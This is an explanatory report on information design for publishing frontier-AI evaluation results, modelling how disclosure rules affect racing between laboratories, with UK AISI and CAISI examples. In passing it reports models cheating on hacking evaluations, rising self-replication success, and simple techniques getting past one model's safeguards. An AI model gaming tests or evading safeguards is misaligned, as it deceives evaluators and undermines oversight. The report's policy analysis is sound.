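# Information design for AI capability disclosure: what evaluation results to publish, aggregate or withhold

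## What a capability disclosure regime is and what information design adds

A capability disclosure regime is the set of rules that determines who learns what after a public body has tested an advanced AI model. Several governments now run institutes that test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. After a test, an institute can publish the model's name and score, publish only a summary, such as a rating or a remark about the field as a whole, give the result to the developer alone, or say nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of evaluators who work inside the companies they assess, describes a similar range, from no disclosure to detailed or continuing public reports. Keeping results private may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the review and removes public pressure on the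 developer to fix what the evaluators found.

Rival developers are among those outsiders. A published score reaches customers and legislators, but it also shows every competitor roughly where it stands, which may change how careful that competitor decides to be. Information design, a branch of game theory, studies how someone who controls what self-interested players find out, but cannot give them orders, can influence their behavior. A testing institute would like to discourage developers from racing.

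### Racing and the price of safety

Here, a laboratory is any company or state project that builds frontier AI. A laboratory races when it gives up safety work to gain speed or performance over a rival. It is tempted to do so because the staff, computing power and time used to check a model for dangerous behaviour cannot also be used to improve the next one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) formally models this trade-off for states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. The winner gets the prize, but unsafe use may cause a disaster that hits every state. In the model, a race usually becomes more dangerous as it becomes more "decisive", that is, as a small lead in performance gives a larger chance of winning.

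This can happen even if nobody is reckless. In September 2026, leaders of the big American AI firms came out in favour of slowing down, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may still reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies ask for regulation partly for this reason, because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in the race was associated with unsafe choices, though that pattern came from exploratory analysis of a short and stylised game.

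So it matters what a laboratory knows about the gap between itself and its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they discover that they are close. In a plainer account of the same work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that without public information an actor may wrongly believe that it is behind and start racing needlessly.

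### Beliefs, messages and equilibrium

Suppose that two laboratories do not know whether the gap between them is small ("close") or large ("far"). Game theorists call this unknown fact the state. Each laboratory has a *prior*, its belief before any news, and both put the chance of "close" at 0.4. The institute knows the gap from its tests and has announced a *disclosure rule*, which fixes in advance the probability of each message for each result. It always publishes "narrow" when the gap is small. When the gap is large, it publishes "wide" two times in three and "narrow" otherwise. A real institute probably wouldn't choose its messages at random, but a rough category that groups some large gaps with the small ones has the same effect.

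A laboratory that reads "narrow" revises its belief to a *posterior*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that the state is "close" is the probability that the state is "close" and the message is "narrow", divided by the total probability of "narrow".

P(close | "narrow") = (1 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

The posterior is zero after "wide", because the institute never publishes that word when the gap is small. It publishes "narrow" 60 per cent of the time, so the average posterior is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4, which is the prior. The average equals the prior under every disclosure rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that a sender can produce any distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior, and no other distribution. An institute can therefore influence when laboratories become alarmed, but it cannot make them believe,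 on average, that the gap is larger than they thought.

The laboratories' payoffs depend on the gap between them and on whether each races or stays careful. When the gap is small, each gets 4 if both stay careful and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6 and its careful rival gets 0. When the gap is large, the contest is nearly decided and racing only adds risk. Averaged over which laboratory is ahead, a careful laboratory then gets 4 and a racing one gets 1, whatever the other does.

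A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* gives each player a plan for every message it might receive, such that no player can expect to do better by changing only its own plan. Let p be the probability that a laboratory assigns to "close". Against a careful rival, racing brings an expected payoff of 6p + (1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and care brings 4. Against a racing rival, racing brings 1 + p and care brings 4(1 − p). In both cases, racing brings more than care when p exceeds 0.6. If the institute says nothing, p stays at 0.4, and in the only equilibrium both laboratories take care. Under the rule with "narrow" and "wide", they race after "narrow", when p is 2/3, and take care after "wide".

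All of this assumes that the institute keeps to its announced rule after it has seen the result, which economists call *commitment*. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate its value with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she always acquits, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that produces incriminating evidence against every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Such evidence turns up in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

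The scheme works only because the prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds. If he could choose his words afterwards, he would always announce guilt, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. The scheme involves no lie, since the judge knows how much the evidence is worth. Kamenica and Gentzkow think it is reasonable to assume this kind of commitment in some settings. For example, the big medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. An institute that publishes its disclosure rule before it starts testing is attempting something similar.

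### Why more information can do harm

A laboratory with no rival to worry about should never turn down a test result. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) sets out the general theorem, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removes its restriction to finitely many outcomes. The theorem relies on the idea of garbling. One message is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise or merging categories, without looking at the state again. "Above 50" is a garbling of an exact score, and is called a coarsening because it only merges categories. The rule with "narrow" and "wide" is a garbling of the plain truth because somebody could produce it by leaving every "close" alone and relabeling one "far" in three as "close".

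Blackwell's theorem states that every decision maker, whatever her prior and aims, does at least as well with the original message as with a garbled version of it, since she could add the noise herself. Conversely, if one message is at least as good as another for every decision maker, the second must be a garbled version of the first. Many pairs of tests therefore have no ranking that holds for every user. With two states, as here, Blackwell shows that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. One user may prefer a test that never misses a close race but raises many false alarms, while another may prefer a test with the opposite faults.

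The theorem covers a single decision maker whose outcome depends only on their own choice and chance. It can fail when other people respond to the same news. The classic demonstration concerns insurance. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers people whose claims to corn pay out differently in two possible states. In a two-farmer version with the paper's quantities of 200 and 80, wet and dry years are equally likely. One farmer will harvest 200 sacks in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, and the other the reverse. Both dislike risk, so they agree beforehand to pool the crop and split it equally, which guarantees each of them 140 sacks.

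If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer with the good harvest coming no longer has any reason to share, and the deal falls through. Before the forecast, each farmer faces an even chance of 200 or 80 sacks. Under the logarithmic utility that Hirshleifer uses, that gamble is worth the same as about 126 guaranteed sacks (the square root of 200 × 80). The early news therefore leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of about 14 sacks, although the total harvest has not changed. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of such people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

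He set limits on this claim. Public news does no harm if people trade before it arrives. If they can still change what they produce, it has real value, which they must weigh against the lost insurance. Private news can benefit the person who has it. In his numerical example, where everybody holds identical claims, knowing the state for certain raises one person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 if nobody else knows it, or to 10.88 if that person also speculates on it. Announcing the state to everybody leaves expected utility at 9.54.

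Economists call the loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with the idea. Hatchondo also describes a survey of families with an inherited form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of those interviewed, 57 per cent declined a free genetic test, and one of the reasons they gave was fear of losing health insurance.

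In the race between the two laboratories, ignorance serves the same purpose as the insurance contract, because both laboratories take care as long as both think a close race unlikely. The table below gives the expected payoffs from the game above. The middle column shows what one laboratory gains from learning the message while its rival stays careful, and the last column shows what each gets when both learn it and respond.

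| Message | One laboratory learns | Both laboratories learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "Narrow" or "wide" | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| The true state | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The values in the middle column rise, as Blackwell's theorem requires. In the last column, any news makes the outcome worse, and the vague message is more harmful than the full truth because it leads laboratories to race in some cases where the gap is large and they would have held back with better information. Silence is still not a good rule in general. With a prior of 0.7 instead of 0.4, both laboratories race when they hear nothing and get 1.7 each, and publishing the truth raises that to 2.6.

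### Choosing information instead of payments

Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, define the field as one where the designer commits to what the players will learn but cannot change the outcomes or force anyone to act, so the payoffs stay as they are. Mechanism design, the wider field, also lets the designer set the rules and payments, such as who gets a licence or what a violation costs. In the game above, a fine larger than 2 would stop racing in both states, whatever the players knew. Imposing the fine requires the legal power to do so and some way to observe racing, and a body that only tests models may have neither.

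Other research on AI regulation starts from mechanism design. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for instance, studies a regulator facing AI providers that keep their data, model weights and training methods private. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2026), in *Information Design and Mechanism Design*, treat the two approaches in one framework for screening problems, such as a seller sorting customers who know their own tastes. The distinction between information design and mechanism design is also less clear in practice, since a published score can influence customers and investors and so change the payoffs.

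Two general lessons from Bergemann and Morris apply directly to an institute. The designer often does best by obscuring some information selectively, and has less influence the more the players already know. Laboratories can try one another's released models, so an institute's influence comes mostly from what they cannot learn that way.

### Where the theory comes from, and how far it has reached AI

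The theory grew partly out of work on coordination. In 1974 Robert Aumann showed that players who each receive a private recommendation from an outside source can reach outcomes that they cannot reach by choosing independently, and in 1987 he derived this "correlated equilibrium" from the assumption that every player is a rational Bayesian. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal (2010) studied a sender who commits in advance to what it will reveal. The best policy generally pools states into coarse groups, according to the summary of their result in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026). In 2011 Kamenica and Gentzkow gave the general treatment for one sender and one receiver. Bergemann and Morris combined these lines of work in 2016, with many players and a designer who has information that they lack. They showed that such a designer can achieve exactly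 the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, which are patterns of play in which no player gains by ignoring its recommendation. Their 2019 survey took the name "information design" from Ina Taneva and listed applications from school grades to bank stress tests, which are probably the closest to an AI institute's problem.

Applications of information design to AI mostly address other problems. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) makes a possibly misaligned AI the sender and its human user the receiver, and examines how much the user can still gain. Guo and Spiess study which features of a case an algorithm should show a human decision maker. Neither setting includes rival developers.

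The race models do, but they take the information as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three fixed regimes, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. Fudenberg and Koh compare capabilities that rivals see immediately with capabilities that stay hidden for a fixed time. They find that hiding makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This result differs from that of the game above because nobody can alter the gap in that game, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh the gap results from what the firms have just been doing, so publicity lets each firm check on the other.

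Two further papers come closer to the choice of a disclosure rule. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, laboratories decide whether to share evidence of danger, and exaggerating a warning through selective disclosure can destroy trust in it. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (2025), which is not about AI, finds that promoting disclosure uniformly may backfire and that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best when firms choose their own policies. Because a subsidy is a payment, this is closer to mechanism design than to information design. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) briefly reviews the models of AI competition and lists none in which a public body chooses the message. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have solved for the best disclosure rule in an AI race, so anyone who wants one has to adapt the methods of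 Bayesian persuasion to the race models themselves.

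## List what can be published and what a rival learns from it

An institute that has tested several frontier models has six broad options. It can publish scores under each model's name, publish only whether each model passed a threshold, publish an estimate of the gap between the leading laboratory and a follower, describe trends across the industry, report privately to each developer, or say nothing. The options get less detailed in that order, but a rival can still learn everything it wants to know about the gap from a less detailed message.

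### A small example

Suppose that a leader and a follower take a test marked out of 100 and that five results are equally likely.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 10 | close |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | close |
| 90 | 50 | 40 | far |
| 90 | 20 | 70 | far |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | far |

Two of the five results are close, so the prior probability of a close result is 0.4, as in the previous section's game. We assume for now that neither laboratory knows any score, even its own, until the institute sends its message. The posterior after each message is the share of close results among the results that fit it.

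| What the institute releases | Message | Probability of "close" |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, by name | any of the five pairs | 1 or 0 |
| Pass or fail, with the pass mark at 45 | both pass; only the leader passes | 2/3; 0 |
| The gap | 10; 40 or 70 | 1; 0 |
| The best score in the industry | 90; 60 | 1/3; 1/2 |
| Each laboratory's own score, in private | leader reads 90; 60 | 1/3; 1/2 |
| | follower reads 80; 50; 20 | 1; 1/2; 0 |
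| Nothing | | 0.4 |

If both models pass, for instance, three results remain possible and two of them are close. The probability that the race is close is then 2/3, the same as after "narrow" in the earlier game, where laboratories raced once it exceeded 0.6. If those payoffs apply to leader and follower alike, this pass mark sets off a race in three cases out of five. With a pass mark of 70, both models pass only when they score 90 and 80, which proves that the race is close. The probability of a close race is 1/2 if neither passes and zero if only the leader does.

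Every option is a coarsening of the named scores, since a rival who has both scores can work out the rest. But each option isn't always a coarsening of the one before it. A rival who knows only that both models passed can't work out the gap. One who knows only that the gap is 40 can't work out the best score or tell whether the follower passed, because the follower's score could be 50 or 20. Only silence is a coarsening of every other option.

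A rival can learn as much about whether the race is close from the published gap as from the full scores. An institute that publishes a gap estimate instead of named scores hides each model's level but still reveals how close the competitors are, which is the fact most likely to start a race.

A competitor can also combine a private report with a public one. A follower that has privately learned its own score of 50 cannot tell whether the race is close. If the institute then publishes the best score in the industry, the follower can calculate the exact gap. The leader learns nothing new, because the best score is its own. A private report and a trends report that are each fairly harmless alone can therefore together tell one competitor the size of the gap while the other remains uncertain.

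### Scores by named model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many results from its hacking tests under the models' names. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, released on 1 December 2026, covers three OpenAI models on a test called Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results measure what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do.

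*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A rival that has never run a model on Zero Energy learns from this OpenAI's level and roughly what such an attack costs, but not the gap between OpenAI and itself. A rival with its own score on the same range, perhaps from a private AISI report, can calculate that gap.

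Sometimes AISI does the comparison itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks this spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6 per cent. Anyone could see that the two leading models were less than three points apart. Removing the names would not have hidden much from the laboratories, since each can recognise its own score and, with only two competitors, work out which belongs to the other.

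A published score is still a noisy measure. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model it as

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the validity of the test. B falls as models solve the easier items, or as developers see the items or tune their models to them. Suppose that the true gap is 10 points and that each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. The follower will then come out ahead by luck about 8 per cent of the time. If validity halves, the noise in each score doubles, and the follower comes out ahead about 24 per cent of the time. So a rule that looks like full disclosure gradually becomes a vaguer one if the institute keeps using the same test.

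A test's success rate can quickly stop separating models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models have already solved it on every finished run, although time and cost still separate them. Test conditions add further uncertainty. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and it has also shown that raising the limit on computing power changes an agent's measured capability.

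According to Esposito and Zhang, publishing test items damages a test because developers can train on them, while publishing the procedures improves it. An institute could therefore explain how it tests and scores models without releasing the questions.

### Pass or fail against a threshold

OpenAI's top risk category for hacking is "Critical", and Constantin reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models belong there. The label is coarser than the scores, since both models get it even though one took about a third as long as the other. A rival that saw only the label would know that OpenAI had crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

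This example uses OpenAI's own threshold, which limits what a competitor can infer. If each company sets its own threshold, two companies can both announce that they have passed and still be far apart in capability. An institute that wants comparable labels has to set a common threshold, which lets competitors infer more. A laboratory whose model failed then knows it is behind when it reads that a rival's passed. If its own model also passed, it learns only that the rival's is above the threshold too.

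### An estimate of the gap

AISI publishes its estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It then found closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

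That gives AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It does not claim that open-weight developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model of its time but still behind the American leaders. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

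pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on many tasks and converts the estimate to a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

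DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate was larger, mostly because CAISI used different tests. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. A rival would think the race was close if it read DeepSeek's figures, but not if it read CAISI's. If an institute publishes no estimate of the gap, rivals are left with the developers' figures.

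The gap also depends on the skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall ability, but matched Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind in general and four months behind in hacking. A single published number would make a laboratory that cares mainly about one skill too relaxed or too worried.

An institute can also withhold some comparisons while publishing others. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step simulated attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5, but does not break down the second figure by company. In a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never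 gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

Moonshot learns from the pooled results how far it is from the American frontier, but an American laboratory learns little about the other American laboratories. Pooling results this way is probably right if the institute worries most about a race among the leaders, but it works badly once the separate figures are published. AISI had already reported that Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6.

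### Trends across the industry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI intended it to show general progress, not to compare models or developers. Most of its charts track the best result to date. For example, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50 per cent of the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Success rates on tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

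A laboratory that AISI has tested can use such a chart to roughly estimate the gap between itself and a rival, as in the example above, if its private score comes from the same tests. Readers without a score cannot. If the best result jumps in a month when only one leading laboratory released a model, readers can also guess which laboratory was responsible. The report also quotes outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so even a document built around trends includes a gap estimate.

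Published trends may also affect how rivals behave. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and it has since reported that the doubling has sped up. A laboratory that reads this may conclude that a lead is worth less than it thought, because everybody is moving quickly, or that it can't risk pausing. There is no direct evidence on which reaction is stronger.

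### Private reports and silence

Before the Trends Report, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Rivals learn nothing directly from a private report. The developer may learn a good deal by comparing the result with what is already public, and it can publish a flattering result unless the terms of the test forbid it. Rivals would then start to treat a missing result as a bad one.

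Silence has the same problem. It leaves the probability of a close race at the prior of 0.4 only if the institute stays silent whatever it finds. If the institute publishes large gaps, which calm laboratories down, but withholds small ones, laboratories that know this will take silence as proof that the race is close. If it also withheld half of the large gaps, silence would raise the probability only to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57, just under the point at which racing becomes worthwhile.

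Rivals can also learn the size of the gap when an institute publishes nothing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates it independently using Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on Irregular's hard challenges with real software and hardware rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A well-informed laboratory's starting belief in December 2026 therefore already includes a lot of public testing, so an institute adds the most information through tests that only it can run.

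### What the law makes developers publish or report

The law also requires developers to post some information on a public website and to send other information only to a government office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These submissions are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From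 2027 the office will publish a yearly account of incidents in anonymous and aggregated form.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

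The EU's AI Act relies more on confidential reporting. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they hand over technical documentation to the authorities only on request. The code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, asks developers of the most capable models to send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, with evaluation results. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

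None of these duties produces a ranking of developers. Published frameworks show which capabilities a developer considers dangerous, and published summaries show roughly whether it thinks its model has reached them. This is like publishing a pass or fail result when each developer sets its own pass mark.

The laws tell rivals least about models that developers use internally and have not released, which may be where the real gap is. The think tank IFP warns that automating AI research inside a leading company could widen the difference between its internal models and the ones the public can use, and it recommends that companies publish information on how far that automation has gone. Competitors could then estimate the leader's position much better than they can from any test of released models. There are good reasons for IFP's proposal, including the government's need to prepare, but its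 effect on racing would need separate attention.

### A live case of partial disclosure

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. The statement names no algorithms and gives no methods, but says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies also moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

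The companies published a coarse category and kept the exact result for a private audience. Defenders can learn from the category which way to move without knowing what is broken. Rivals learn that two laboratories reached results of this type at about the same time, which suggests a small gap between those two, and that the problem is solvable. A competitor that had not thought the problem worth the computing power now has a reason to try, even without the method.

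Readers immediately tried to narrow the category. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, and notes that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Each such exclusion leaves less hidden. An institute planning a vague message should expect the same and ask what readers could deduce by combining it with a few leaks. The two companies also decided what to say after they had the results, so nobody could know in advance what a vague statement from them would mean.

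### The other readers

A rule that calms laboratories may fail everybody else, so the institute has to decide how much weight the other readers get.

People who defend computer systems probably have the strongest claim. AISI gives them as a main reason for publishing the gap between closed and open-weight models, because the gap is the time they have before strong hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. Defenders who overestimate the gap will patch too late. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar head start. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

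Attackers also read published evaluations. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and they name the model. That warns defenders, but it also tells criminals which free model to download. AISI handles part of this problem by withholding the details of its high-risk tasks. Publishing a score is less dangerous than publishing instructions for an attack, though naming a model with weak safeguards is nearly as dangerous.

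Buyers want named scores and prices, and trends are of almost no use to them. CAISI's cost comparison is the kind of information they need. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive across seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model on price. When buyers switch in response, the laboratory that scored lower loses revenue, which gives it an extra reason to optimise for the score.

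Legislators use published results to justify action. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in critical areas of national security. Barry's estimate for the same model is six to seven months, so the committees may have read more into the evidence than it supports. Their first set of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative". A published gap can intensify a race between states through politics, even if no laboratory changes its plans. But a legislature without figures can't make good rules about the technology, and closed briefings reach only a few members.

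A named score helps investors see which laboratory is ahead and decide where to put their money. The capital they provide can also make a small lead more valuable to the laboratory that holds it, which works like higher decisiveness in a race model. The fall in Bitcoin suggests that vague news hurts investors too.

The institute can write all of this as one objective. For any disclosure rule, let P be the probability that the laboratories race and H the harm to the public when they do. Let D, B, L and I be the expected net benefits to defenders, buyers, legislators and investors, and A the expected harm from what attackers learn, all measured against saying nothing. The value of the rule is then

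V = D + B + L + I − A − H × P

In the example with five results, silence gives P = 0 and V = 0. Publishing the gap gives P = 0.4, so it beats silence only if the readers' combined net benefit exceeds 0.4H. The pass mark at 45 reveals less but gives P = 0.6, so the benefit must exceed 0.6H. These numbers depend on the prior. If laboratories were already racing when nothing was published, P would be 1 under silence, and almost any news that calmed them would be an improvement.

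The weights are a political choice, and an institute that leaves one out has in effect set it to zero. The institute should also check whether two readers need the same number. Defenders need to know the gap between the closed frontier and the models that anyone can download. A race among the leading laboratories depends more on the gaps between those laboratories, which defenders mostly don't need to know. For Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI published the open-weight gap but pooled the leaders' results. This serves defenders and does less to encourage racing, though each open-weight developer can still see how far it has to go.

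## Compare the three simplest rules: nobody learns, each learns its own result, everyone learns all

The previous section's objective assumed that a laboratory either races or does not. A real laboratory can also cut safety by a little or a lot, depending on where it thinks it stands in the race. Two models of technology races can be used to calculate how much safety remains under the three simplest rules, leaving aside intermediate rules such as pass marks.

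### The race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the model and applied it to states.

Each of two laboratories has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Safety precautions slow a laboratory down, so its performance is k = x − s. The laboratory with the higher performance wins and deploys its system, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

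A laboratory gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The parameter η is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets an enmity of 0.4 to mean that a laboratory regards its rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 3, a laboratory with the highest possible capability can take every precaution and still outperform a reckless rival whose capability is below 2.

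Performance turns into victory through a logistic contest function:

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a performance lead affects the chance of winning. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and more than 99 per cent of the time at m = 60. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better performer always wins, which is the limit as m goes to infinity and has simple solutions.

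### How careful each laboratory is

If a laboratory reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises, and each extra victory is worth s − (1 − η)s = ηs when both laboratories are equally careful. But the laboratory also adds a risk of ε in every case where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal.

If nobody learns anything, not even its own capability, both laboratories choose the same s and each wins half the time. The difference between their capabilities has a density of 1/μ at zero, so the cut raises the chance of winning by ε/μ. The gain is εηs/μ and the loss is ε/2, which gives

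s = min(1, μ/2η)

If each laboratory learns only its own result, a laboratory with capability x wins whenever its rival is weaker, which has probability x/μ. The loss from the cut is therefore εx/μ. Performance rises by 1 − s′ for each extra unit of capability, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The cut therefore carries the laboratory past rivals in a band of width ε/(1 − s′). Balancing gain and loss gives ηs = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

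s = min(1, x/(η + 1))

If everyone learns everything, the gap decides. A follower can win only by being less careful than the leader by more than the gap, which earns it at most s − gap. Letting the leader win earns it (1 − η)s. It gives up when ηs is no larger than the gap, so the leader can afford

s = min(1, gap/η)

The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s for the winner. With private results, the winner's capability has density 2x/μ², and for μ of at least η + 1 the integral is

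∫₀^(η+1) (1 − x/(η+1)) (2x/μ²) dx = (η + 1)²/3μ²

With public results, the gap Δ has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², and for μ of at least η the integral is

∫₀^η (1 − Δ/η) (2(μ − Δ)/μ²) dΔ = η/μ − η²/3μ²

For smaller μ, the risks are 1 − 2μ/3(η + 1) and 1 − μ/3η respectively. The table works out four cases.

| μ | η | Nobody learns | Each learns its own | Everyone learns all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4/27 (0.15) | 8/27 (0.30) |
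| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/9 (0.56) | 5/12 (0.42) |
| 1.44 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

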